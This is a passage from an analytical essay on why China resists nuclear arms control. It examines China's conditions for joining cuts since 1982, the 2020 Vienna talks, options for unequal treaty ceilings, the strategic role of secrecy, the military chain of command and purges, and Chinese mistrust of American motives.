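| June 1982 | Stop testing, improving and making nuclear weapons, and cut them by 50 per cent | Stop too, and reduce on an agreed scale with the other nuclear states |
| September 1984 | Stop testing, improving and making nuclear weapons, and agree on substantial reductions | Attend a conference of all nuclear states on further measures |
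| July 2020 | The United States comes down to China's level | Join talks the next day |
| November 2025 | Make drastic, verifiable, irreversible and legally binding cuts | Join multilateral negotiations when conditions are ripe |

Critics suspect that Beijing toughens its conditions whenever the superpowers seem likely to meet them. The record only partly supports them. China had dropped the 50 per cent figure by 1984, when American and Soviet negotiators were not meeting, and its new condition was arguably easier. According to the United Nations record of China's speech that year, the superpowers needed only to have "agreed on" substantial reductions, whereas Huang had wanted them to carry the reductions out. But China also offered less in return, since it would attend a conference but did not promise any cuts.

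The suspicion fits the next few years better. According to the United Nations record, the Chinese speaker told the General Assembly in 1985 that the superpowers, which had resumed talks in Geneva, could still destroy each other with half their weapons. That had been just as true in 1982, when China was offering to join after a cut of that size. By 1986 both superpowers had said they were ready to halve their strategic weapons. China welcomed this, according to the United Nations (1986) record, but did not say that its own turn was approaching.

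Speakers at the 1982 session put the world's arsenals at 40,000 to 50,000 warheads, nearly all of them American or Soviet. In January 2026 the American and Russian military stockpiles totalled 8,100 warheads, or 10,462 including retired ones awaiting dismantlement. Even from the lower 1982 estimate to the higher 2026 count, the total has fallen by about three-quarters. China did not join the reductions when they reached the halfway point, or at any time since.

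A Chinese official could fairly answer that Huang set other conditions too. The Soviet Union last tested a nuclear weapon in 1990 and the United States in 1992, but Russia and the United States have not stopped improving their weapons. The cuts have also stopped, and the American stockpile has hardly changed in a decade. Many of the remaining American warheads are in storage, and crews could put them back on missiles, so the reductions in deployed weapons are not irreversible. They have also not been legally binding since New START expired in February 2026. On a literal reading of the white paper, the United States and Russia are further from meeting China's condition now than when the paper came out.

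A weakness of this defence is that no nuclear power has ever met a condition that includes an end to all improvement, and China does not meet it either. In the same white paper, the government says it is improving its early warning, its command systems and its missiles' ability to penetrate defences.

### Empty seats in Vienna

China made this argument most publicly in 2019 and 2020. Russia wanted to extend New START, which was due to expire in February 2021. In April 2019, the Trump administration instead began seeking a new agreement with Russia that might also include China, according to China Brief's *Beijing Rejects Any Involvement in Nuclear Arms Limitation Talks* (2020). In December, the administration invited China to a separate two-way dialogue on strategic security, but China did not take up the offer.

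The United States argued that China should be included because a treaty between two countries made no sense when a third was building freely. Marshall Billingslea, the president's envoy for arms control, said that China had been "totally unconstrained for the past three decades" and had built between 1,000 and 2,000 medium-range missiles. He also said that China was close to violating Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliges every party to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race.

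China declined an invitation to join American and Russian negotiators in Vienna on 22 June 2020. The Americans set out Chinese flags in front of empty seats anyway, and Billingslea posted a photograph of them and called China a "no-show". Fu Cong, head of the arms control department at China's foreign ministry, complained that the Americans had displayed the flags without China's consent.

Fu gave a fuller answer in Beijing on 8 July. He said China "would be happy to participate the next day" if the United States was ready to come down to China's level, as reported in Reuters' *China ‘happy’ to join nuclear talks if US cuts arsenal*. He added, "But actually, we know that's not going to happen." Fu expected the United States never to meet his condition, so the offer amounted to a refusal.

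Fu said that the American arsenal was about twenty times the size of China's, which is close to published estimates if retired American warheads are counted. SIPRI's figures for January 2020 were about 5,800 American warheads, including retired ones, and 320 Chinese warheads, or 18 to 1. Without the retired warheads, the ratio was about 12 to 1.

Other officials were less accommodating as the year went on. In August Cui Tiankai, the ambassador in Washington, said that it was "not yet the right time". In October Geng Shuang, a senior diplomat at the UN, called three-way talks "unfair, unreasonable and infeasible" and said that China would never take part in them. China's answer had gone from a conditional yes to a permanent refusal in about three months. A government with a real threshold in mind would probably have repeated it, though diplomats often harden their language when the other side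 keeps pressing, and the change may mean no more than that.

Fu called the invitation a ploy to give Washington a pretext for walking away from New START. Geng called it a trick to let the United States escape its own duty to disarm. Fu's charge had some basis. The administration never extended the treaty, and in October it turned down a Russian offer of one more year because Moscow would not also freeze its warhead numbers. But President Biden extended New START for five years in early 2021 without asking China for anything. China's diplomats did not become more forthcoming after that, which suggests the pretext was not their main objection.

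### Do the numbers still support the argument?

China is right that the United States and Russia hold most of the world's nuclear weapons. In 1984 it told the General Assembly that the superpowers had over 95 per cent of them. Today the United States and Russia hold 93 per cent of the combined American, Russian and Chinese military stockpiles. If China reached 1,000 warheads and the other two stockpiles did not change, the American and Russian share would be 89 per cent.

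The ratio between China and the United States has changed much more. It is now about 6 to 1, or 8 to 1 if retired weapons are counted, and would fall below 4 to 1 if China had 1,000 warheads. Feng calls China's argument "perhaps compelling" on the ground that its stockpile is nearly ten times smaller than either the American or the Russian one, but that is only roughly true, and only if retired weapons are included. By building more warheads, China makes Fu's condition easier to satisfy. To reach China's level today, the United States would have to give up 3,080 warheads, or 83 per cent of its stockpile. If China had 1,000, the United States would have to give up 2,700.

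The premise about responsibility has wide support. At their 1985 Geneva summit, the American and Soviet leaders acknowledged that they had a special responsibility for ending the arms race, and most non-nuclear states agree. Billingslea's reading of Article VI does not refute this, because the article applies to all parties but does not require them to move at the same time.

China can reasonably insist that the United States and Russia cut first, but it is less reasonable for China to expand its own arsenal while it waits. For fifteen years, New START placed legally binding limits on the two largest arsenals and none on China's, which is roughly the sequence China's argument calls for. Yet China's stockpile more than doubled in the last seven of those years.

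China replies that its force was so small that doubling it changes little, and the government says in the white paper that it has always shown "the utmost restraint". The gap of about 3,000 warheads gives this argument some support. China also argues that it must respond to missile defence, and the government criticises Golden Dome by name in the white paper.

The missile defence reply is better, but it undermines the argument about numbers. If China is building because of interceptors, American warhead cuts alone would not satisfy it. If the United States cut its arsenal to 620 warheads and kept Golden Dome, it would destroy fewer Chinese missiles in a first strike, but it is hard to believe that China would then readily negotiate.

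Some outsiders think the argument is just cover for the build-up. China Brief predicted in 2020 that China would resist limits until it reached or neared parity. Sean King, a consultant, told Feng that "Beijing wants more nukes, not fewer". Neither the build-up nor the official argument can show whether they are right, because a China that wanted only a secure deterrent would make the same argument. The answer would become clear only once China had a force it considered adequate while the United States was still well ahead.

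### Could a treaty allow for unequal forces?

Negotiators have more options than a treaty that freezes China's inferiority or one that permits a build-up. The table applies a few of the options to the two countries' military stockpiles.

| Arrangement | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ceilings at the present American level | 3,700 | up to 3,700 | as low as 1 to 1 |
| Freeze at present levels | 3,700 | 620 | 6 to 1 |
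| Both sides cut by half | 1,850 | 310 | 6 to 1 |
| American freeze, Chinese ceiling of 1,000 | 3,700 | 1,000 | 3.7 to 1 |
| United States cuts to 2,000, Chinese ceiling of 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2 to 1 |
| United States cuts to China's level | 620 | 620 | 1 to 1 |

Americans worry that equal ceilings at a high level would allow China to expand its arsenal sixfold under a treaty. A freeze worries the Chinese because it would keep their arsenal smaller than those of the largest powers. Equal percentage cuts would be hardest on China's smaller force, even though they sound fair. Fewer Chinese warheads would survive an attack, and those that did would face as many interceptors as before.

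Unequal ceilings would allow some Chinese growth and preserve some Chinese inferiority, the two outcomes the premise warns about, but only in amounts both sides had agreed to. If the Pentagon's projection is right, a ceiling of 1,000 warheads would not constrain China before about 2030, and it would give the United States a limit on China's arsenal, which it now lacks. The treaty could also expire after ten years, as New START was originally meant to, so China would not be accepting a smaller arsenal permanently.

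There is precedent for unequal limits. In 1972 the United States agreed to temporary limits of 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles for itself and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union, because it was ahead in bombers and in missiles with several warheads. Congress objected and asked that future treaties not give the United States lower limits than the Soviet Union. That objection would not arise with China, because the United States would have the higher limit.

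A less encouraging precedent is the Washington naval treaty of 1922, which allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five American and five British tons. Many Japanese officers saw the ratio as an insult as well as a military handicap, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. Chinese officials might react similarly to a formal ratio. In the white paper the government insists that arms control be "just, reasonable and nondiscriminatory", and it would struggle to describe a treaty that formalised China's inferiority that way at home. On the other hand, China has been content since 1992 with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, an unequal agreement that favours it by allowing China and four other countries to have nuclear weapons and forbidding them to everyone else who signs.

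China does support at least one measure that would preserve an American lead. In the white paper, the government backs a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons, which would leave the United States and Russia with far larger stocks than China's. China risks little by supporting it, because it insists on negotiating the treaty in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus and has been deadlocked for most of the past thirty years. The other four recognised nuclear powers have announced moratoriums on production in the meantime, but China has declined to do so.

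Limits on launchers would suit the present balance better than limits on warheads. Silos are visible from space, and the 350 that China has been building equal half of the 700 deployed missiles and bombers that New START allowed each side. A ceiling on intercontinental-range launchers could therefore be equal or nearly equal for China, Russia and the United States without forcing drastic cuts on any of them. China could object that some of its silos may be empty and that American missiles carry more warheads on average, but these are much better reasons to negotiate over what counts as a launcher than to refuse to negotiate.

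China has more land-based medium-range missiles than the United States, so if the ceiling also covered them, the principle that the largest arsenal should shrink first would require China to take the lead. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up such missiles in a 1987 treaty, which the United States left in 2019. China was never a party, and now has about 300 launchers for the DF-26 alone. Yet in the white paper the Chinese government demands that the United States stop deploying such missiles in Asia, and defends its own by citing China's vast territory and volatile neighbourhood.

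China could say that most of these missiles are conventional and that it needs them against American ships, aircraft and bases near its coast. This is a serious military argument, but it rests on what China needs, and the United States and Russia can justify their own large arsenals in the same way.

### Measures that limit no weapons

The argument about unequal arsenals is weakest against proposals that do not limit weapons. Hotlines, advance notice of missile tests, and meetings where officials explain their nuclear policies to each other do not make any country's inferiority permanent. A smaller nuclear power might even gain more from these measures, since it has more to fear from an opponent's mistake.

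China's practice supports this. China and Russia have an agreement to notify each other of ballistic missile launches, although Russia's stockpile is much larger than China's. In 1998, when the gap between the Chinese and US arsenals was much wider than it is today, the two countries declared that they would not target nuclear weapons at each other. Even at the July 2020 press conference, Fu said China was ready to discuss all issues related to reducing nuclear risks among the five recognised nuclear powers, Reuters reported.

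In the white paper, the government tries to extend the argument to risk reduction. It says that nuclear forces, policies and security environments differ so much that no risk-reduction measure can apply to every country, and it criticises those who create crises and then call for lower nuclear risks. The first point would justify designing different measures for different pairs of countries, as China and Russia have done. The second is a complaint about American conduct and has nothing to do with the size of anyone's arsenal.

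The gap between the arsenals gives China a reasonable argument for refusing equal limits and a weaker one for refusing any limits. It does not explain why China would reject a hotline or break off a dialogue.

### Trump's two thousand warheads

Before the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Feng thought Xi might suggest that Trump and Putin reduce their stockpiles first. Some of Trump's remarks that week sound as if he had heard such a proposal. He told Fox News that "they" look at him and agree to a deal, but then ask whether he will cut American nuclear weapons by two thousand. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti published the remarks in translation in *Трамп назвал сокращение ядерного арсенала сложной задачей* (2026).

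This is not good evidence of a Chinese offer. Trump was talking about a deal with both Russia and China, and "they" could mean either or both. He added that such a cut would probably be hard for them too, which makes sense for Russia, with its 4,400 warheads, but China does not have two thousand to give up. The agency published the story on the morning of the summit, apparently before the three leaders had met, so Trump may have been recalling an earlier conversation or imagining a future one. China has not published any such request, and Xi did not publicly repeat the demand that others cut first.

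If the request did come from Beijing, it was much more modest than Fu's. A cut of two thousand would leave the United States with about 1,700 warheads, still nearly three times as many as China. That cut would be 54 per cent of the American stockpile, close to what Huang Hua asked for in 1982.

After the summit Trump said Xi agreed with him on the concept of limiting nuclear weapons, according to Reuters' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard* (2026). The next day he called China's build-up "hot and heavy", according to AP's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says* (2026). He told Reuters that he would keep raising the subject, but that it was very hard for anyone with 4,000 nuclear weapons to say "we'll give up half".

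## Secrecy: protection for the arsenal and a barrier to talks

China has never published the size of its nuclear arsenal, and its officials defend this as policy. Fu Cong said in 2020 that China needed "a certain degree of ambiguity in terms of its numbers" for its nuclear strategy to be effective, as Lo reported in *American hostility means China can't come clean*. A country with few missiles can protect some of them by hiding them. But two countries can't agree to halve their arsenals unless each knows how large the other's is, and treaties like New START require each side to list what it has and where.

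### Intentions and capabilities

When American officials ask China to be more transparent about its nuclear capabilities, they usually want to know how many warheads it has, which missiles carry them and how many more it plans to build. Chinese officials prefer to talk about intentions, above all their country's no-first-use pledge. According to Rust, the government says in its November 2025 white paper that transparency about intentions and policies matters most, and that any transparency must be voluntary and suit a country's own conditions.

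Wu Riqiang, now a professor at Tsinghua University, explains this preference in a chapter of *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*. Most Chinese scholars think capabilities matter only between hostile countries. The United States worries about North Korea's nuclear weapons but not about Britain's. Western scholars reply that armed forces take years to change, while a government can change its intentions quickly or lie about them.

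Gallagher traces part of the disagreement to political culture. Americans expect voters and business partners to demand information so they can hold others to their commitments. Chinese officials tend to think that obligations come from the general nature of a relationship, so they would rather know whether the United States regards China as an adversary or a partner than count American weapons.

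A promise about intentions does little to help an American planner decide now how many missiles to order for 2035. China also discloses only some of its intentions. Wu considers China the most transparent country in the world about when it would use nuclear weapons, but concedes that it says almost nothing about its future nuclear plans.

There is some secrecy even about China's no-first-use pledge. For *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (2015), Cunningham and Fravel asked Chinese experts how China would respond to a conventional attack on its nuclear forces. They were told that the government had decided but would not reveal its decision. One expert argued that this uncertainty could deter such an attack while letting China keep its pledge. Beijing is therefore withholding one of the intentions American planners would most like to know.

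### How a small force survives

Wu sets out the military case for secrecy in *Certainty of Uncertainty* (2013). Retaliation is "assured" if some weapons would survive even a surprise attack. Wu lists four ways to ensure this. A country can build so many weapons that the survival of any one hardly matters, or keep at least one very quiet missile submarine at sea at all times. It can also keep missiles in silos on alert and launch them on warning, or keep mobile missiles constantly moving at random, which is very hard in practice.

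In 2013 China had about 240 warheads and stored most of them away from their missiles. Its submarines were noisy, and its mobile launchers spent peacetime in garrisons or tunnels. China relied on what Wu calls first-strike uncertainty, an attacker's doubt about whether it could destroy the whole arsenal. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu modelled Soviet and American attacks on China and found that Chinese retaliation was "far from assured" in 1984, 2000 and 2010. Wu concludes that China sets a very low standard for effective deterrence.

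China's missile crews work hard to stay hidden. In Wu's account, based largely on Chinese press reports, launchers leave their tunnels for concealed sites when China's leaders see signs that an enemy is preparing to attack. If crews learn that a satellite is about to pass overhead, they stop and camouflage their vehicles. Cunningham and Fravel found that Chinese doctrine for protecting the missiles emphasised concealment first and mobility later.

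Wu cites Iraq's mobile Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War as an example of successful hiding. The United States and its allies carried out 1,460 strikes against them, but there was no evidence that they destroyed a single launcher. Wu warns against assuming China would do as well, because American intelligence watches China's nuclear forces much more closely in peacetime than it watched Iraq's missiles.

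In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) studied whether a proposed network of American radar satellites could follow China's DF-31 missiles. Li doubted it could track them continuously if crews took fairly simple countermeasures, but could not guarantee that the missiles would survive a nuclear attack, because the American arsenal was so large. Most of the experts Cunningham and Fravel consulted thought poor targeting intelligence was one of the main obstacles to a disarming strike. Some American scholars think the United States is already much better at finding mobile missiles than this suggests, and artificial intelligence may make them even easier to find.

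Secrecy is also a cheap way to strengthen deterrence. Yao Yunzhu, a Chinese general whom Cunningham and Fravel quote, argued that a country with a no-first-use policy should not waste money on weapons it cannot use, and that for such a country "dependence on opaqueness to bring about greater deterrent value is a wise choice".

### Fifty launchers: an illustrative example

Suppose a country has 50 launchers with one warhead each, and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying any launcher it has located. If the attacker has located all 50, about five survive. If it has located only 30, about three of those survive along with the 20 it missed, leaving about 23.

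The table adds a country with ten times as many launchers. It also adds the missile defence from the earlier example, which has 44 interceptors with a 50 per cent hit rate. The last column assumes that exactly the average number of warheads survives.

| Force | Launchers not located | Average surviving | Warheads getting through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 launchers | 20 | 23 | 6 |
| 50 launchers | none | 5 | 0.01 |
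| 500 launchers | 200 | 230 | 208 |
| 500 launchers | none | 50 | 28 |

If the small country published an accurate list of its launchers' locations, it would lose nearly all its ability to retaliate. The large country would lose more launchers by publishing such a list, 180 compared with 18, but about 28 of its warheads would still get through. This arithmetic underlies an argument Wu has heard many Chinese scholars make in dialogues with Americans. They say the United States could reveal exactly how many weapons it has without weakening its deterrent, but China's small arsenal would be less likely to survive if China revealed how many weapons it had and where they were.

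The example also shows that the argument depends heavily on missile defence. Even an attacker that has located all 50 launchers has only about a one in 200 chance of destroying them all. If it has no interceptors, the five warheads that survive on average could destroy five cities, and few leaders would start a war at that risk. Golden Dome therefore gives China a reason to keep its secrets as well as to build more missiles.

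### What declarations and inspections would reveal

The United States and the Soviet Union made their nuclear relationship work in almost the opposite way. Under their treaties, they exchanged the coordinates of their missile bases and promised not to use concealment to impede verification. They could accept this openness because both had very large forces. Wu notes that Britain and France can publish figures on their arsenals because their deterrents depend on quiet submarines. An enemy who knows how many missiles they have still does not know where the submarine on patrol is.

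Wu thinks China could disclose the rough size of its arsenal without harm, and that announcing missile tests could strengthen deterrence by showing an enemy what China can do. But Wu would keep exact numbers, storage sites, and the missiles' precise range and accuracy secret, because an attacker could use them to plan a disarming strike or prepare countermeasures.

The launcher example supports this distinction between numbers and locations. An attacker that has found 30 launchers may believe it has found them all. If China credibly announces it has 50, the attacker learns that it has missed 20 and has more reason to hold back. An exact total would help the attacker only if it had found nearly everything and wanted to know whether to keep looking. Fu defended ambiguity about numbers, but hiding locations protects China much more.

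Inspections would reveal more than a declaration would, because inspectors see how a force operates. In 2013 Wu wrote that a DF-21 launch unit had six trucks, including the launcher, and that crews could launch Chinese missiles only from sites surveyed in advance. If inspectors learned what those convoys looked like, or which roads led from the tunnels to the launch sites, that knowledge would make American satellites more useful for years. A declared list of garrisons would go out of date as soon as the launchers dispersed, so it would help an attacker most in a surprise attack.

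McKeon and Melamed point out that China has no experience of the intrusive inspections that most American-Russian agreements required. But China does not object to inspection on principle. According to Wu, the Chinese government and Chinese companies welcomed inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, while the US Senate attached restrictions to them. Gallagher reports a consensus among Chinese security experts that verification is an integral part of arms control treaties, though they may not accept the same measures outside a treaty. The two governments discussed site visits in 2026. However, visits to chemical plants or test sites do not help locate mobile missiles.

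### Who in Beijing knows

Most of the officials who talk to foreigners about China's nuclear weapons do not control them. The Central Military Commission, the body through which Xi commands the armed forces, controls the nuclear forces directly. Cunningham and Fravel describe a chain of command that runs from the Commission through the missile force's headquarters to its bases and launch brigades. The missile force, called the Second Artillery until the end of 2015, is now the Rocket Force. Wu stresses that China's political leaders make nuclear strategy and the missile force only carries it out.

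Diplomats have no place in this chain of command, but the foreign ministry's arms control department usually speaks for China in nuclear talks. If its officials do not know the military's plans, or are not allowed to discuss them, they can explain China's no-first-use policy and criticise missile defence but cannot say what the silos are for. An American delegation may then think they are being evasive when they do not know the answer or are not allowed to give it.

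The evidence that Chinese diplomats lack information is mostly indirect. In *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, Zhao (2024) writes that policymaking has become more secretive under Xi, that traditional nuclear experts have been sidelined, and that the military is shielded from outside oversight. Shortly before foreign researchers revealed the silo fields, senior Chinese experts, including leading military ones, were still arguing that China's deterrent was largely credible. Zhao infers that they did not expect a rapid build-up. According to Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted*, Zhao has more recently written that many top officials and experts are uninformed about the government's nuclear strategy.

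The official reaction to the discovery of the silos is consistent with this. State media said they were windmills, and the government did not comment. Officials later said China was modernising its arsenal for "reliability and safety reasons". Zhao finds it hard to see how a larger arsenal is safer, and points out that if American weapons had driven the build-up, the government would have had every reason to say so. The officials may have had no better explanation, or they may have had one and been under orders not to give it.

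Wu has another explanation for why Chinese participants leave some questions unanswered in dialogues. China often develops a technology to avoid falling behind and decides later whether to deploy it. It mastered the neutron bomb in the 1980s but never deployed it. When foreigners asked what the weapon was for, Chinese officials had no clear answer because the government had not decided. This explanation is plausible for a research programme but not for more than 300 silos, because China must have decided to build them.

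### The general who did not visit

Contact with the missile force itself could be difficult to arrange. In October 2005 the American defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, visited its headquarters near Beijing. The Associated Press reported that the commander, General Jing Zhiyuan, said no foreigner had entered the building in its 39-year history, and that Rumsfeld signed an otherwise empty guest book. The Jamestown Foundation's *Meeting the Man behind the Missiles* describes a slide presentation on command structure and training, followed by a discussion between Jing and Rumsfeld. Jing also repeated China's no-first-use pledge.

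In April 2006 President Hu Jintao told President Bush in Washington that he would arrange talks with China's military on nuclear issues. The Americans also invited Jing to visit General James Cartwright, head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces. Fourteen months later neither plan had a date. The Washington Times (2007) reported that Richard Lawless, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress he was concerned by China's "apparent reluctance" to discuss nuclear matters openly. Chinese officials blamed scheduling problems.

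The two governments finally held official talks on nuclear policy in April 2008. In 2009 U.S. Strategic Command received General Xu Caihou, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission who outranked Jing. In January 2011 Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced that Jing had accepted a new invitation. According to *Chinese general to visit US base* (2011), Americans had been inviting Jing and earlier commanders for decades. All had declined, though they had travelled to countries such as Sweden and Bulgaria.

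The military may have overruled Hu, but he may also never have pressed the point, and relations with Washington were difficult for other reasons. Xu's visit shows that the military did not object to visits to Strategic Command as such. It may have objected to sending the officer who knew most about the missiles. Jing could decide what to show Rumsfeld in Beijing, but in Nebraska the Americans would have set more of the agenda.

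A few hours before Gates met Hu on that trip in January 2011, the Chinese air force flew its new J-20 stealth fighter for the first time. Gates told reporters that China's civilian leaders had seemed surprised by the test. Hu may have been pretending, and the test did not involve nuclear weapons, but the episode suggests that civilian leaders do not always know what China's armed forces are doing, even when it matters for diplomacy.

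### The purges

The people in charge of China's nuclear forces have changed repeatedly since 2023. In July 2023, Xi replaced the Rocket Force's commander and its political commissar with officers from the navy and the air force. In October 2025 the Communist Party expelled the new commander, Wang Houbin, along with eight other senior officers, including a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of the Commission's other vice chairman, Zhang Youxia.

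The purges have probably made dialogue harder. An officer who has watched two sets of superiors disappear has little reason to speak freely to Americans. China may also have lost useful experience. In *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (2025), Wu writes that unofficial dialogues let missile officers observe international nuclear discussions and build the expertise and confidence for official ones. The Pentagon stopped supporting these dialogues in 2019, so few of today's senior officers can have attended one recently. Commanders brought in from other services are less likely to have attended one at all.

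On the other hand, the purges may have strengthened Xi's control over the military and made it easier for him to order it to take part in talks. They cannot explain China's reluctance before 2023, and they did not prevent the arms control talks of November 2023, four months after the first removals.

### What satellites already show

Foreign researchers found the three silo fields in commercial satellite images in 2021 (Wieninger, *China’s Nuclear Rise*, 2025). Eight years earlier, Wu had written that China's silos, unlike American and Russian ones, were invisible on Google Earth. The discovery is a problem for the argument that secrecy protects China's missiles, because anyone can now look up online where hundreds of them might be.

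Li Bin expected something like this. According to Wu's summary, Li argued that high-resolution commercial images would make some kinds of concealment pointless. He also thought that as China's weapons became more survivable, the country would rely on keeping their locations uncertain and could be more open about how many it had. This is a good argument for publishing the total, but it does not apply to silos, whose locations are fixed.

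China can still hide which silos contain missiles. After the first field came to light, the missile expert Jeffrey Lewis suggested that China might be planning a "shell game", moving a small number of missiles among many silos, according to The War Zone's *China Increasing Its Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Silos By A Factor Of Ten*. American intelligence believes about a third of the new silos are loaded, according to Arms Control Today's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*. An attacker aiming two warheads at each silo would need 640 to cover all 320 silos in the three fields, more than a third of the warheads the United States deploys. If inspectors had shown the attacker which third were loaded, it would need only about 214.

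Satellites have therefore made the contents of the silos a more important secret than their locations. But a government can let others count its missiles without showing them where each one is. In 1979 the Carter administration planned to move 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters in the American West. The shelters would have had openings in their roofs so that Soviet satellites could check from time to time that there were no extra missiles. President Reagan cancelled the plan in 1981, mostly for reasons unrelated to verification. China could offer something similar for its silos, though not easily for launchers hidden in tunnels.

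### What secrecy costs China

The main American complaint is that Chinese secrecy forces other countries to assume the worst. The Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) reports that uncertainty has led some American officials to assume that China has abandoned no first use and wants parity with the United States. The centre considers both possible but not necessarily most likely. Secrecy is meant to protect China's arsenal, but it would help create a threat to that arsenal if the United States built weapons to match these assumptions.

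About fifteen years ago Phillip Karber, an American professor, and Viktor Yesin, a retired Russian general, argued that China had thousands of warheads. Wu complains that such beliefs led some foreign scholars to oppose further cuts in their own countries' arsenals. In 2013 Wu responded by estimating that China had 1.8 tonnes of weapons plutonium and 16 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. At 4 kilograms of plutonium and 25 of uranium per weapon, that was enough for 450 to 640 warheads. Wu assumed that China kept half the material in reserve and so estimated that it had 200 to 300 warheads.

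The calculation shows that outsiders can estimate the maximum size of China's arsenal without China's help, but only roughly. The later estimate cited above put China's plutonium at 2.9 tonnes, about 60 per cent more than Wu's figure. On Wu's assumptions, that would be enough for 725 warheads rather than 450, although China would run out of uranium before it could build that many.

Wu mainly replies that openness can only solve problems caused by misunderstanding. If the United States fears China because China is becoming stronger, better information about Chinese missiles will not reassure it. Chen Zhou, another Chinese scholar, expects that the United States would find pretexts to criticise China even if China became more open. They may be right about the rivalry as a whole, but the United States could still misjudge whether China will have 1,000 warheads or 1,500, and it is making expensive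 decisions based on its estimate.

Cunningham and Fravel identify a more dangerous risk in China's ambiguity about how it would answer a conventional attack on its nuclear forces. The ambiguity is meant to deter such an attack, but American planners who doubt the no-first-use pledge may want to destroy those forces early in a war. They judged in 2015 that China was accepting this risk to avoid the expense of a larger arsenal. China has since built much of that larger arsenal and kept the ambiguity, so it now has the expense and still runs the risk.

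### Does a larger arsenal need less secrecy?

By Wu's reasoning in 2013, China should need secrecy less than it used to, because it has moved towards three of the four routes to assured retaliation. Its stockpile has grown to about 620 warheads, its silos and warning satellites could support launch on warning, and Wu wrote in 2025 that its submarines had reportedly begun continuous patrols. If even a third of its new silos are loaded, China has far more missiles that could reach the United States than the roughly 60 that Cunningham and Fravel counted in 2015.

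Wu accepts much of this. In the 2025 article, Wu argues that China should emphasise risk reduction more as its forces grow, but says that its nuclear establishment still worries about future American weapons and missile defences. Rust suggests that greater confidence in the arsenal's survival may make China more open to voluntary measures. Rust also warns that a sudden end to secrecy could mean that China was moving away from its defensive posture. A country that wanted to intimidate its neighbours would have good reason to publicise its missiles.

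Habit may also slow any move toward openness. Wu writes that China used to classify everything connected with the military, which made sense when it faced serious threats, and has few procedures for declassifying anything. The address of the missile force's headquarters remained secret even after several foreign delegations had visited it. Officials used to this system risk more by revealing too much than too little.

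China's openness has sometimes depended more on trust than on the size of its arsenal. In the 1980s and 1990s, when China had far fewer missiles that could reach the United States, it let American scientists visit almost all its nuclear weapons research facilities and its test sites. Chinese officials knew that some of the visitors were intelligence officers. The exchanges ended after Congress's 1999 Cox Report accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

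Some Chinese scholars want their government to disclose more about its arsenal now. Jiang (2026), of Fudan University, has called for separate dialogues among the United States, Russia and China to improve nuclear transparency. In his book chapter, Wu recommended publishing an upper limit of 300 or 500 warheads. The arsenal has outgrown both figures, but publishing a higher limit would serve the same purpose without revealing to an attacker the location of any launcher. The government did not give a limit in its 2025 white paper.

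## Mistrust: arms control seen as a means of containment

Many Chinese officials and experts suspect that the United States proposes arms control to constrain its rivals, and that even harmless-looking requests are part of an effort to contain China. They doubt that Washington wants China to publish an upper limit on its arsenal for the reasons it gives. If those were the real reasons, publishing the figure would do China little harm.

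Mistrust here means doubt about the other side's motives. It differs from a conflict of interests, which would remain even if each government knew the other's motives for certain. The dispute over Taiwan is mostly a conflict of interests. Beijing wants the United States to stay out of any war over the island, Washington wants to be able to intervene, and each knows what the other wants.

Mistrust played a large part in a 2016 dispute over an American missile defence battery in South Korea. Zhao writes that Chinese technical experts genuinely believed the battery's radar would help the United States intercept Chinese missiles bound for the American mainland. American experts generally dismissed the idea. Beijing concluded that Washington was hiding the radar's real purpose, while Washington thought Beijing was exaggerating the threat to damage the American alliance with South Korea. Engineers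 from the two countries could have worked out together how much the radar would help, but political tension kept them from discussing it in any depth.

In *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition*, Wu argues that a country bent on expansion regardless of the consequences will treat concessions as weakness, whereas restraint and clear communication work best with a country that wants to keep things as they are. Wu adds that the hardest part is judging the other side's intentions.

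### How widespread the suspicion is

Hiim and Trøan found that many Chinese strategists regard American calls for arms control as a trap, meant to lock in US nuclear superiority, weaken China's deterrent and give Washington the moral high ground. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, an authoritative Chinese military text, describes arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers try to protect their advantages.

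These suspicions are older than the Trump administration. When President Obama called for a world without nuclear weapons, Chinese observers dismissed the idea as "hollow talk" and pointed to American spending on new weapons. They welcomed President Biden's extension of New START but still expected his administration to preach arms control while pursuing superiority. According to Zhao, almost all Chinese experts discount even American self-restraint as a manoeuvre to entice China into policies that would make it less safe. This belief is very hard to change because American restraint and American build-ups both seem to confirm it.

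American officials have sometimes reinforced this mistrust. In 2020, while pressing China to join arms control talks, Marshall Billingslea said that the United States knew how to win arms races and could "spend the adversary into oblivion".

We know much more about what Chinese experts write than about what Chinese leaders believe. Experts are under pressure to expose American hypocrisy, though Zhao thinks most of them believe what they say. They also have little influence on Xi. Two episodes from 2020 are better evidence of the leaders' views. The Ministry of State Security reportedly warned Chinese leaders to prepare for armed confrontation with the United States as a worst case. Later that year, Beijing feared that Washington might be planning a surprise attack before the presidential election, and General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, telephoned his Chinese counterpart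 to reassure him. Leaders who thought an attack was possible would readily have doubted an offer of arms control.

### The bomb, the islands and the approach to Moscow

China's nuclear programme began in response to an American threat. In 1955, during a confrontation over two small islands held by Taiwan, the United States pledged to defend them with nuclear weapons. Gallagher writes that Mao authorised a full-scale weapons programme that year because he had decided that China needed its own bomb to resist American coercion and Soviet domination.

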